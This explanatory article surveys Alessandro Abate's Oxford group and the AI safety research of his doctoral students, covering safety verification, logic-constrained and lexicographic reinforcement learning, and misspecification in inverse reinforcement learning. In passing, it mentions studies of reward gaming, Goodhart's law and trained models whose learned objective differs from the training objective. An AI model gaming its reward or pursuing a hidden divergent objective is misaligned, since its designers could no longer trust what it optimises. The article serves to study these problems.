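# Alessandro Abate's influence through doctoral students on AI safety research

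## Abate's Oxford group and the students who work on AI safety

Alessandro Abate is Professor of Verification and Control at the University of Oxford. He leads the Oxford Control and Verification group (OXCAV), which develops mathematical methods for showing that a machine will behave safely. Much of that work concerns engineered systems such as smart energy and autonomous vehicles. Since the early 2020s, several of Abate's doctoral students have also worked on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. The main three are Joar Skalse, who studies how a machine can go wrong in learning what people want; Lewis Hammond, who studies cooperation between AI systems; and James Fox, who works on causal models of strategic situations. It is hard to say how much of their work goes back to Abate, because some of them cared about the subject before they came to him and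 most had other supervisors too.

Abate trained as an electrical engineer. He earned his first degree at Padua in 2002 and his doctorate at Berkeley in 2007, under the control theorist Shankar Sastry, according to the IEEE Control Systems Society's page *Alessandro Abate*. He then did postdoctoral research on systems biology at Stanford and was an assistant professor at TU Delft in the Netherlands from 2009 to 2013. The IEEE, the professional body for electrical engineers, named him a 2024 fellow for "verification and control of stochastic hybrid systems", which is not about AI as such. His Oxford group, OXCAV, now describes its field as "safe AI and assured autonomy", and its members use machine learning and game theory alongside control theory.

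### What formal verification asks for

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system meets a stated requirement, or computing the probability that it does. The requirement, called a specification, states precisely what the system must or must not do. For example, "keep this room between 70 and 80°F for the next ten hours" is a specification, but "keep the room comfortable" is too vague to be one. Testing gives weaker assurance because a system that passes a thousand tests could still fail the next one, whereas a proof covers every run that the model allows. The proof doesn't cover anything the model leaves out, so the guarantee depends on how accurately the model represents the system.

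That model is often a Markov decision process (MDP), which describes an agent making one choice after another. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It also has a reward function $R$, which scores each step, and a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In reinforcement learning, where a machine learns a policy by trial and error, the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted total:

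$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big].$$

One of Abate's early papers, *Reachability Analysis for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, addresses a different question about the same kind of model. Amin, Abate and colleagues sought the greatest probability of keeping a system inside a safe set for $N$ steps. In a stochastic hybrid system, part of the state jumps between a few modes (a heater is on or off), part varies continuously (the temperature of the room), and chance affects both. Abate, the second of five authors, was still a doctoral student at Berkeley when they presented the paper in 2006 at HSCC, the main conference on hybrid systems. HSCC gave the paper a Test of Time award in 2024.

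The method works backwards from the end. Write $K$ for the safe set and $V_k(s)$ for the best achievable probability of staying in $K$ from step $k$ through step $N$, starting from state $s$. With finitely many states and actions, the recursion is

$$V_N(s) = \mathbf{1}_K(s), \qquad V_k(s) = \mathbf{1}_K(s)\,\max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{k+1}(s'),$$

where $\mathbf{1}_K(s)$ is 1 if $s$ is in the safe set and 0 if it isn't. (Temperature is continuous, so Amin and colleagues have an integral in place of the sum.) At the last step nothing more can go wrong, and the value is simply 1 inside $K$ and 0 outside. One step earlier, the value of a safe state is the best chance that any action offers of being safe at the end. The calculation repeats this back to step 0. The actions that attain the maximum at each step make up a "maximally safe" policy. The states where $V_0$ is at least 0.95,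 say, are the starting points from which some policy keeps the system safe with that probability.

Suppose the best action in every safe state gives a 0.99 chance of staying safe for one more step, and $N$ is 100. Then $V_{100}$ is 1, $V_{99}$ is 0.99, $V_{98}$ is 0.9801, and so on back to $V_0 = 0.99^{100}$, which is about 0.37. So a system that is 99% safe at each step will probably fail within 100 steps. To be 99% safe over the whole run, its chance of failure at each step can be only about 1 in 10,000.

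Amin and colleagues tried the method on a thermostat that controls one heater for 600 one-minute steps. The heater can respond late because, after a command to switch, it has a 0.8 chance of switching in any given minute. An ordinary rule, which turns the heater on below 70°F and off above 80°F, let the temperature leave that range in some simulated runs. The maximally safe policy kept it inside with probability 0.991. That probability fell to 0.978 for a band of 72 to 78°F and to 0.802 for 74 to 76°F. In the narrowest band, no starting temperature gave a probability above about 0.86, so no controller can achieve 0.95 there.

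These figures are better as an illustration than as data about heating. At the cooling rate printed in the paper, a room at 75°F with the heater off would lose more than 6°F in a minute and drop out of the narrowest band. At least one of the printed settings is therefore probably a misprint, though the recursion doesn't depend on them.

The recursion multiplies, whereas a reward adds up. If a thermostat gets one point for every minute in range, a run that strays for 10 minutes out of 600 still collects 590 points, over 98% of the maximum. Under the specification, the same run fails. The safety problem can be written as a reward if failure is permanent, the only point comes at the end for never having failed, and there is no discounting. But somebody has to notice that the obvious reward sets a different objective. Much of the students' work starts from such gaps between a reward function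 and what its designer wanted.

The method is also limited in practice because the computation grows quickly with the number of rooms. Amin and colleagues divided the temperature range into 100 values. With three rooms, the same grid would have a million combinations of temperatures, before counting which heater is on. In 2008, Abate, Prandini and colleagues extended the theory to safe sets that change over time in *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*. They used several rooms as their running example, but the computation was still demanding. Later work such as *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming* (2022) still starts from the exact recursion and relies on approximation to produce numerical results. For a large AI system, the computation can't even begin, because nobody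 has the system's transition probabilities or an agreed safe set.

On his page at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, Abate explains why he cares about "AI existential safety", meaning the prevention of extinction or a comparable catastrophe. He writes that formal verification made him aware of the need to assure safety in fields like aeronautics and critical infrastructure, and that modern AI raises the same need, above all where machines interact with people. He expects the problem to grow as more systems involve several agents. He calls it "admittedly perhaps draconian to think of existential risks as we speak", but thinks engineers and computer scientists should be aware of how far AI might develop.

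He lists three areas of relevant research: reinforcement learning under logical constraints, inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward function from observed behaviour) and reinforcement learning with several agents. The last two are close to what Skalse and Hammond worked on. The statement is undated, so it doesn't show whether the students took up Abate's programme or he expanded his description of it to include their work.

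### The supervision record

Skalse is the only one of the main three students whom Abate supervised alone. Abate is the only supervisor named on the title page of Skalse's DPhil (Oxford's PhD) thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025), and on the University of Oxford's *Joar Skalse* page, which gives his leaving date as 5 May 2025.

The speaker biography that Hammond gave the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes work on emerging technologies, lists his supervisors as Michael Wooldridge, Abate and Julian Gutierrez, in that order. Wooldridge is a computer scientist known for work on multi-agent systems, which is Hammond's subject, so Abate is not necessarily the source of Hammond's game theory. In a December 2023 talk, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond said that he had nearly finished his doctorate. According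 to the University of Oxford's *James Fox* page, Abate and Wooldridge jointly supervised Fox, who belonged to a doctoral training programme in autonomous intelligent machines and systems.

Two other students have clear AI safety topics. Ondrej Bajgar has worked on "learning for safety" since October 2021, according to *Current members*, the web page of Konstantinos Gatsis's research group. Gatsis, Abate and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne supervised him jointly. The University of Oxford's *Charlie Griffin* page lists Griffin's supervisors as Abate and Marta Kwiatkowska, who works on probabilistic verification. Griffin holds a publicly funded studentship from September 2023 to March 2027. The summary in *Reward Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, from Britain's public research funder UKRI, is about what agents do when their reward functions are slightly wrong.

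Alec Edwards is a borderline case, because whether his work counts as AI safety depends on whether the term covers certifying control systems or only the concern that capable AI will pursue the wrong goals. Edwards says he is interested in the overlap between AI and formal verification, with the goal of making models safer and more trustworthy. He wrote Fossil 2.0, a tool that produces formal certificates for models of dynamical systems, with Abate and Andrea Peruffo. The University of Oxford's *Alec Edwards* page lists Abate as his only supervisor.

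These students are a minority of those Abate has trained. OXCAV's *Current and Former Members*, a list with entries up to early 2025, includes 16 former doctoral students from Oxford and four from Delft. It gives destinations for only five of the 20. One went to Microsoft Research in New York, one to the Oxford-Man Institute (which studies quantitative finance) and one to TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation. The other two became lecturers, in Surabaya and Edinburgh. None of the five went to an AI safety organisation, but with 15 destinations missing, the list can't show what share of the students went into the field.

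### What the students brought with them

The same list has 16 current doctoral students, three of whom are marked as affiliates of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). FHI, an Oxford research centre that has since closed, studied risks to humanity's long-term future and was one of the first academic centres to work on AI safety. The three entries appear to be those of Skalse, Hammond and Bajgar. So the students most concerned with AI safety also belonged to a second research community in Oxford, which was devoted to the question that Abate called perhaps draconian.

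Skalse was almost certainly interested in AI safety before he began his doctorate with Abate. He was one of four equal contributors to *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, mid-2019). The paper considers whether a trained model might itself be an optimiser, searching for ways to reach some objective, and whether that objective might differ from the one used in training. Abate is not among the authors or the people they thank by name. Skalse's thesis gives no start date for the doctorate, but its acknowledgements place him with Abate by 2021. The Future of Humanity Institute funded his doctorate. The University of Oxford's *Future of Humanity Institute Scholarship Programme* notice advertised full doctoral funding for students starting in the 2019–20 academic year. If that scheme funded Skalse, the paper appeared before he could have begun.

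Hammond had some experience with verification before he joined Abate's group at Oxford. He had been an intern on Imandra, an automated reasoning tool that checks mathematically whether software does what it should, and a research assistant to Jacques Fleuriot at Edinburgh. The University of Oxford's *Lewis Hammond* page lists degrees in mathematics and philosophy from Warwick and in artificial intelligence from Edinburgh.

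Fox's case is less clear because his biography doesn't date his work for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge research centre on threats of human extinction. That job may have come during his doctorate. Before Oxford, he studied physics at Cambridge and spent two summers on the ATLAS experiment at CERN. Bajgar was a research scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute before his doctorate. The institute's *Next steps for departing research scholars* announcement lists him as leaving with an Oxford doctoral offer, funded by a public research council and DeepMind.

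Skalse's thesis is the best evidence of what Abate contributed to any one student's work, because its statement of originality is unusually specific. He writes that Abate supervised the research and commented on the writing. Abate proved none of the theorems, which are Skalse's own except for a group he proved jointly with Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, another student of reward learning. Yet Abate is a co-author of four of the five papers behind the thesis, and Skalse's only co-author on two of those. Skalse explains that he left out other material in the papers that his co-authors were responsible for. The statement doesn't cover who chose the questions or who insisted on exact conditions instead of experiments, which is where a supervisor's influence would mostly be. In the acknowledgements, Skalse writes that the work wouldn't have been possible without Abate, and he also credits FHI's funding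 with making it possible.

In the summary of his studentship on the UKRI page, Griffin says he plans to develop OXCAV's earlier work on reward theory. He names impact regularisation (penalising an agent for side effects), reward gaming and Goodhart's law (the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once somebody optimises it). Skalse's publication list has a paper on each. Abate co-wrote the one on side effects with Skalse, Hammond and Griffin, who worked on it in 2022, before the studentship began. Abate isn't an author of the other two. At least some of the group's work that Griffin plans to build on seems to have come from Skalse.

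## Logical specifications and safety constraints in reinforcement learning

As the thermostat example showed, the obvious reward can set the wrong objective. To avoid this, Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2018) proposed in *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the designer write the requirement in logic and an algorithm build the reward from it. Their agent learns by acting in the environment, so unlike the backwards recursion that Abate worked on at Berkeley, it needs no transition probabilities.

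### From a requirement to a reward

Take the requirement "always avoid the unsafe state and eventually reach the goal". Linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for requirements over time, builds formulas out of labels that are true or false in each state. Here the labels are $u$ for unsafe and $g$ for goal. LTL also has symbols for "always" ($\Box$) and "eventually" ($\Diamond$), so the requirement becomes

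$$\Box \neg u \;\wedge\; \Diamond g.$$

An infinite run of the system either satisfies this formula or doesn't. But the agent's current state doesn't settle the matter, because the goal looks the same whether or not the agent passed through the unsafe state on the way. The algorithm therefore turns the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads the labels step by step and changes its own state in response. This formula needs three automaton states:

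- *waiting*, where the agent has met neither the goal nor anything unsafe
- *done*, where it has reached the goal and met nothing unsafe
- *failed*, where it has met something unsafe, and which it can never leave

A run satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton is in *done* infinitely often, which makes *done* the accepting state.

The algorithm then runs the automaton alongside the MDP, forming a product MDP. Each of its states is a pair $(s,q)$ of an environment state and an automaton state. Reaching the goal safely and reaching it after an unsafe visit now lead to different states, so an ordinary reward function can assign them different values. The agent gets a positive reward for each step into an accepting state and no reward otherwise.

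The formula "keep returning to A and keep returning to B" has two accepting sets. The algorithm rewards the agent once for each set before resetting the list, so the agent can't keep earning reward by staying near A. With "eventually reach the target and stay there", no finite part of a run shows that the final stay has begun. Hasanbeig and colleagues therefore use a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which lets the agent guess that it has begun by taking an extra action. A wrong guess earns no lasting reward.

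### What the proof covers

The main theorem is that the policy with the highest expected reward on the product also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula. The algorithm uses Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. A companion theorem is that the algorithm finds a "satisfying" policy if there is one, but "satisfying" here only means that the probability of satisfying the formula is above zero. If no policy can satisfy the formula, the algorithm finds one that reaches as many of the accepting sets as possible.

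The guarantee requires a finite number of states and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. Because this includes unsafe states, the theorem applies to the final policy but not to the agent's behaviour during training. In *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2019) used neural networks to extend the method to continuous states, but the evidence for this extension is experimental.

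It also needs the right discount rate. Suppose a short route reaches the goal on the first step with probability 0.9 and otherwise hits the unsafe state, while a long route takes 20 steps and never fails. An agent that reaches the goal on step $T$ and stays there, with a reward of 1 per step, has a return of $\gamma^{T-1}/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value in the 2018 experiments, the short route is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ and the long one $0.9^{19} \times 10 \approx 1.35$. The agent therefore learns to take the short route, although the long one is certain to satisfy the formula. The long route has the higher value only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.9945, and the designer can't work out that threshold without knowing the environment. This example contradicts the 2018 proof, which treats the two kinds of maximisation as equivalent for any discount rate. The 2019 version assumes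 a suitably tuned rate and suggests discounting only the steps that earn a reward, so that delay doesn't reduce the return.

The algorithm performed well in small experiments. On a 40-by-40 grid where a robot's move goes as intended 85% of the time, its estimates of the maximum satisfaction probability matched those of PRISM, a standard verification tool that works from the full model. In a two-token version of Pacman with ghosts that usually chased him, the algorithm found a stable winning policy after almost 20,000 episodes, while Q-learning with a reward for winning won only occasionally. On a 5-by-5 grid from earlier work by another group, it needed 50 iterations instead of 600, partly because its automaton had three states instead of six.

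### Several agents with several requirements

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hammond, Abate and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to teams of agents. Its algorithm, Almanac, looks for the joint policy that maximises a weighted sum of the probabilities of satisfying several LTL formulas. All the agents share this objective, so the method does not cover agents with conflicting goals.

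Hammond and colleagues build on the group's 2019 method but point out that it can make an agent favour a shorter path over one more likely to succeed, as in the two-route example. Instead, they discount only the rewarded steps. But in a loop with no reward, and so no discount, each state's estimated value can depend on the others' estimates and never get corrected. Almanac therefore updates states only after they lead to a reward or to a state whose estimated value is zero. It also learns an ordinary discounted value, which it uses only to choose the faster of two policies that are equally likely to succeed.

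Hammond and colleagues proved that Almanac converges, up to an error that depends on how well the policies and value estimates can fit the problem. If each agent stores only its own policy, Almanac converges to a local optimum, where no agent can improve the result alone. If every agent stores the whole joint policy and they share a random seed, it converges to a global optimum, but this requires more memory and computation.

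One of the eight conditions requires that, under any policy, the agents can get from every state of the product to every other. Read literally, this excludes safety requirements such as $\Box \neg u \wedge \Diamond g$, since the agents cannot leave *failed*. However, the algorithm restarts episodes at random, which may be how the condition is meant to hold.

Hammond and colleagues tested Almanac on ten random games for each combination of game size, number of agents (up to five) and number of formulas (one or two). They trained it for 5,000 episodes and compared the result with the true optimum from PRISM. The average error ranged from 0.01 to 0.54 across the 75 combinations that PRISM could handle, with a mean of about 0.2. With a single formula, an error of 0.2 is the difference between succeeding 90% and 70% of the time. These errors are consistent with the theorem, which describes the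 limit of endless training, but they show that such a theorem gives little information about a system that has stopped training.

### Ranking safety above performance

LTL suits requirements that a run either meets or fails. Designers often also want good performance, but never at the expense of safety. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) formalises this as a lexicographic objective, a ranked list of goals in which a lower goal is used only to choose among policies that are best for the higher ones.

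Suppose three policies have these scores:

| Policy | Safety | Performance | Equal-weight sum | Sum with safety × 131 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 5 | 6 | 136 |
| B | 1.0 | 7 | 8 | 138 |
| C | 0.9 | 20 | 20.9 | 137.9 |

The lexicographic rule drops C because it is less safe, then picks B over A. An equal-weight sum picks C. Any weight on safety above 130 puts B first, but a weight that works in one environment can fail in another. If C's safety were 0.99, for example, the weight would have to exceed 1,300.

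The paper presents two families of algorithms. In the value-based family, the agent estimates action values separately for each reward. In each state, it keeps the actions whose safety value is within a small tolerance $\tau$ of the best, then chooses among those by performance. The policy-gradient family adjusts the policy's parameters directly. It gives safety priority and improves performance under the constraint that safety must not fall below the level already reached. Both adjustments run at once, with a slower learning rate for performance.

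Skalse and colleagues proved that the value-based algorithms converge to a lexicographically optimal policy when states and actions are finite, the agent keeps trying every action, and $\tau$ is smaller than the smallest gap between the values of any two actions. They acknowledge that the last condition is strong, because nobody knows the gap in advance. Taken literally, it also rules out ties, and without ties for safety the performance reward would never matter, so they presumably mean the smallest nonzero gap. For any other $\tau$, they bound the eventual loss on the top-ranked reward by $\tau/(1-\gamma)$. With $\tau = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is 0.1, equal to the difference in safety between B and C. The policy-gradient algorithms have whatever guarantee the underlying single-reward method has.

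They compared their algorithms with three existing methods for constrained learning, RCPO, AproPO and VaR_AC, which require the designer to set a numerical limit, such as "expected cost at most 10". In a cart-and-pole task with a safe zone, every method except VaR_AC learned a fairly safe policy, and among these the value-based lexicographic agent earned the most reward. In a grid with unsafe squares, that agent was the safest but earned no reward, while the policy-gradient versions earned the most reward and were about as safe as RCPO and VaR_AC.

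In the last task, an agent drove through a busy junction, with a reward of 10 for arriving and a cost of 1 per collision. With every method, the agent collided about as often as one acting at random, yet its reward rose. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, since the algorithm improves the second objective when the first is too hard. That seems a generous description when the first objective is a safety constraint, because a car that can't learn to avoid collisions should arguably not get better at reaching its destination.

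The lexicographic rule also has an obvious drawback: it gives up any amount of performance for the slightest gain in safety. But unlike a numerical limit, it doesn't require the designer to know what level of safety is attainable. Abate had worked on ranking safety first before the students wrote learning algorithms for it. As Skalse and colleagues note, *Multiobjective optimal control with safety as a priority*, a 2018 paper by Lesser and Abate, treats the problem with dynamic programming.

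### What an ordinary reward can't express

In the table, a weight of 131 correctly puts B first, but it puts C above A, whereas the lexicographic rule puts A above C. Learning algorithms seldom find the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward has to rank the imperfect ones correctly too. Skalse and Abate (2024) therefore say in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a reward expresses a task only if it puts all policies in the right order. "Markovian" here means that the reward for a step depends on the current state and action, not on the earlier history.

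They prove that such a reward can express a multi-objective task only if the task amounts to a weighted sum of the separate rewards. The three policies show why the lexicographic rule fails this test. If the agent follows C with a small probability $p$ and B otherwise, its safety is $1 - 0.1p$ and its performance is $7 + 13p$. The lexicographic rule ranks this mixture below A for every $p$ above zero. A weighted sum gives the same ranking only if the weight on safety is more than $130 + 20/p$, which grows without limit as $p$ shrinks, so no fixed weight works for every $p$.

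Risk aversion causes a similar problem. Someone might prefer a guaranteed 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this by applying a concave function to the total, so each extra point counts for less. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount rates of at least 0.5, no Markovian reward reproduces the standard functions of this kind across all possible trajectories. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already earned, but a Markovian reward depends only on the current step.

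They also introduce "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do, not only what it does. Their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". In a known environment, a designer could list the states from which return is possible and write a reward based on that list. But no single reward expresses the task in every environment, unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible. LTL can't express these tasks either, since its formulas describe only what happens along a run.

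Skalse and Abate place work on avoiding side effects in this category because a side effect is often a loss of options. This work includes the 2022 paper by Griffin, Skalse, Hammond and Abate. Griffin later worked with Abate on game models of safety evaluations.

How damaging these results are depends on how a task is defined. Skalse and Abate point out that if a reward only has to make one chosen policy optimal, a Markovian reward can always do it, provided the policy is deterministic and ignores history. They also say that specialised algorithms can learn many of the tasks that ordinary rewards can't express.

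Changing the specification language doesn't remove the problem. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective, including Markovian rewards and LTL, by whether each can express what the others can. LTL, for example, can't rank three runs that earn one, two and three points, because a formula only sorts runs into those that satisfy it and those that don't.

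### What the designer still has to supply

All of these guarantees depend on what the designer provides, which is the main weakness of the approach. The LTL theorems assume that the agent can read the correct labels in every state. That's easy on a grid where somebody has coloured the unsafe squares red, but much harder for a label like "this answer misleads the user", which nobody can reliably test. If the labels miss some unsafe states, a policy can satisfy $\Box \neg u$ with probability 1 and still pass through those states on every run.

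The formula can also be wrong, or correct only because of how the environment happens to be laid out. In the 2018 grid experiments, one formula requires the robot to reach the target, to stay at the target once there, and to remain on unsafe squares once it enters one. This prevents the robot from entering unsafe squares only because no square is both unsafe and a target. If one were, a robot that ended up on it could satisfy the formula.

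These algorithms don't need a model in advance, but what they learn holds for the environment they trained in, which may be a simulator. Skalse and Abate suggest telling an agent to avoid both unsafe states and states from which it could quickly become unsafe, to leave a margin for the simulator's errors. That requirement is modal, so by their theorem an ordinary reward can't express it across environments.

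Hasanbeig and colleagues trained a new policy for each formula. More recently, in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) train a single policy that can follow formulas it has never seen. They build the automaton as the agent acts and give the policy a numerical summary of what each automaton state still requires. They report state-of-the-art results in a variety of domains, including on complex specifications where existing methods fail. Such an agent can follow a much wider range of instructions, but somebody must still specify which states are unsafe.

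## Joar Skalse on when a learned reward function can be trusted

Reward learning replaces a handwritten specification with a reward function that an algorithm infers from data about people, such as their choices or behaviour. The inferred reward can also be wrong, and nobody can check it directly against what a person wants. Most of Skalse's doctoral research is about how far the algorithm's assumptions can be from the truth before the reward it infers becomes unsafe to optimise.

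### Inferring goals from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is reward learning from observed behaviour. The algorithm sees a policy and looks for a reward function that explains it, which requires a behavioural model: an assumed rule that turns an agent's reward function into its policy. According to Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, most algorithms use one of three models:

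- *Optimality*: the person always takes a best action.
- *Boltzmann rationality*: the person takes better actions more often. The probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is proportional to $e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$, where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected discounted total from taking $a$ and acting optimally afterwards. The "temperature" parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly the person favours better actions.
- *Maximal causal entropy*: the person maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, with a weight $\alpha$ on the bonus.

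Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between three options worth 10, 5 and 0. An optimal person always picks the first, but would do the same if the values were 10, 0 and 5, so their choices don't show how they rank the other two. A Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta = 0.2$ picks the options 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. These percentages show the ranking but not the values, since options worth 20, 15 and 10 would give the same percentages. The reward is only partially identifiable, meaning that several reward functions fit the behaviour however much data the algorithm has.

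Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Skalse and Abate proved that two reward functions rank all policies the same way exactly when some combination of three operations turns one into the other. The first multiplies the reward by a positive constant. The second moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the expected reward. The third, potential shaping, adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to each step from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\Phi$ is any function of the state. Over a whole run, the added terms cancel except for one that depends only on the starting state, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

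If the Boltzmann or entropy model is correct, IRL recovers the reward up to shaping and shifts of reward between outcomes. The learned reward then ranks policies correctly in the environment where the person acted. But people don't follow any of these models exactly, and the difference between the assumed model and how they actually behave is called misspecification.

### How much error each model tolerates

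Let $f$ be the behavioural model that the algorithm assumes and $g$ the one that produced the data. If the true reward is $R_2$, the algorithm observes $g(R_2)$ and returns some $R_1$ that would explain it under $f$. Skalse and Abate call $f$ robust to misspecification with $g$ if

$$f(R_1) = g(R_2) \;\Longrightarrow\; R_1 \equiv R_2.$$

Here $\equiv$ can mean that the two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. The definition also requires that $f$ differ from $g$, that $f$ lead to an equivalent reward when $f$ is correct, and that $f$ be able to produce every policy that $g$ can.

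A short lemma shows that if $f$ works when it is correct, it is robust to exactly the models $g = f \circ t$ that differ from $f$, where $t$ replaces each reward with an equivalent one. Suppose $f$ is robust to $g$, and let $t(R_2)$ be the reward that the algorithm returns when the true reward is $R_2$. Then $f(t(R_2)) = g(R_2)$ by construction, and robustness means that $t(R_2)$ is equivalent to $R_2$. Conversely, if $g = f \circ t$, any $R_1$ that fits the data satisfies $f(R_1) = f(t(R_2))$, so it is equivalent to $t(R_2)$ and therefore to $R_2$.

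Applied to the three standard models, the lemma gives these results:

| Assumed model | Learned reward ranks all policies correctly | Learned reward has the right optimal policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | Not guaranteed even if the model is correct | Under no misspecification |
| Boltzmann rationality | If only the temperature is wrong | If the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often |
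| Maximal causal entropy | If only the weight $\alpha$ is wrong | Under a condition with no simple description |

For example, suppose the person has options worth 10, 5 and 0, and picks them 67%, 9% and 24% of the time. An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality will correctly identify the first option as best but rank the third above the second. The learned reward function is good enough if the agent will find the optimal policy, but not if it has to choose between imperfect ones.

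The paper won an outstanding paper award at AAAI, a major AI conference, in 2023. Its most surprising result is that a wrong discount rate or a wrong transition model can give a learned reward with the wrong optimal policies. A wrong discount rate can do this if the output of the model of human behaviour doesn't change under potential shaping, and a wrong transition model can do it if that output doesn't change when reward moves between outcomes. All three standard models of behaviour have both properties. Skalse and Abate point out that researchers usually choose the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily, and that it can be hard to work out afterwards which rate a person was using.

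### A wrong discount rate

A three-state example from their later work shows what goes wrong. A person can go straight from the start to the end or detour through a middle state. To use illustrative numbers, the person has a discount factor of 0.90 per step, while the algorithm assumes 0.95.

| Reward function | Direct route | Detour, first step | Detour, second step | Value of detour at 0.95 | Value of detour at 0.90 |
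|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 8 | 0 | 10 | 9.5 | 9 |
| Learned | 8 | −86 | 100 | 9 | 4 |

The person values the detour at 9 and the direct route at 8. Under the algorithm's assumption, the learned reward gives the same two values and therefore fits the behaviour perfectly. But at the person's real discount rate, the learned reward makes the detour worth only 4, so an agent that optimised it would take the wrong route.

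A better estimate of the discount rate doesn't remove the problem. If the algorithm assumed 0.901, rewards of −9,001 and 10,000 for the two steps would again make the detour worth 9, but at 0.90 it would be worth −1.

An error in the transition model has a similar effect. Suppose the model assumes that an action leads to outcome A or B with equal probability. Rewards of 1 for A and 1 for B then have the same expected value as rewards of 101 and −99, so an observer can't tell them apart from behaviour. If the true chance of A is 0.4, the first pair still averages 1, but the second averages −19.

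### Measuring the difference between two rewards

The 2023 analysis only determines whether two reward functions are equivalent, so it can't distinguish a slight error from a disastrous one. Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount rate would give a nearly correct reward function, but left the question for later. To answer it, they needed a way to measure the distance between reward functions.

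Subtracting one reward from the other and taking the size of the difference is a misleading way to compare them. By this measure, $R$ is far from $1000R$, which ranks all policies the same way, and $0.001R$ is very close to $-0.001R$, which ranks them in the opposite order. Testing the learned reward on held-out data has a different weakness, because an agent that optimises the reward will end up in situations that the data didn't cover.

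The solution of Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, is to remove the harmless differences before measuring. The version that Skalse and Abate use takes three steps:

1. Among all rewards that differ from $R$ only by shaping and moves between outcomes, find the smallest one, $c(R)$.
2. Divide it by its size to get $s(R) = c(R)/\lVert c(R)\rVert$, or leave it alone if it is zero.
3. Take half the distance between the results: $d(R_1,R_2) = \tfrac12 \lVert s(R_1) - s(R_2)\rVert$.

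The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in the opposite order. The two rewards in the table above are at distance 1 when the discount rate is 0.90, because there is only one choice to make and a different option is better under each reward.

What makes the measure useful for safety is its connection to regret, the value lost by following the wrong reward. Write $J_i(\pi)$ for the expected total of policy $\pi$ under $R_i$. For each environment there is a constant $U$ such that, whenever $R_2$ rates $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$,

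$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U\,\Big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\Big)\, d(R_1,R_2).$$

If $R_1$ is the true reward and $R_2$ the learned one, a small STARC distance between them guarantees that no policy change that increases $R_2$ can greatly reduce $R_1$. Skalse and colleagues also proved a lower bound of the same form, so a large distance means that some such change does greatly reduce $R_1$. Any other measure with both properties agrees with theirs up to constant factors. In their experiments, STARC distances tracked worst-case regret more closely than two earlier measures, EPIC and DARD. Unlike EPIC, however, STARC requires the environment's transition probabilities.

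Using this measure, Skalse and Abate (2024) showed in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that their earlier presumption was wrong in the worst case. If the assumed discount rate or transition model is wrong by any amount, however small, no standard behavioural model can guarantee a learned reward within a distance of 0.5 of the true one. That distance is large, corresponding to an angle of 60 degrees between the two standardised rewards.

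They also found that for any continuous behavioural model, including Boltzmann rationality and causal entropy, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can lead to a reward that ranks policies in almost the opposite order. This is because someone who cares very slightly about an outcome behaves almost the same as someone who cares very slightly about avoiding it. Excluding small rewards doesn't help, since a reward can be large only because of shaping that doesn't affect the ranking. Some error in the observed policy is unavoidable in practice, because the algorithm has to estimate the policy from a limited number of observations.

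These are worst-case results, so their importance depends on how likely the bad cases are. The learned rewards in the detour example are strange, with a huge penalty followed by a huge reward. An algorithm biased towards small rewards might instead learn 8 for the direct route, 0 for the first step of the detour and 9.47 for the second. At 0.90, the detour would be worth about 8.5, and the agent would correctly take it. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of their negative results, but the designer would have to be confident that the true reward was among those left.

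Skalse and Abate note in a longer paper combining their results that Chan and colleagues found in 2021 experiments that misspecified models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. So IRL may often work tolerably well, although the theorems rule out a general guarantee that it will.

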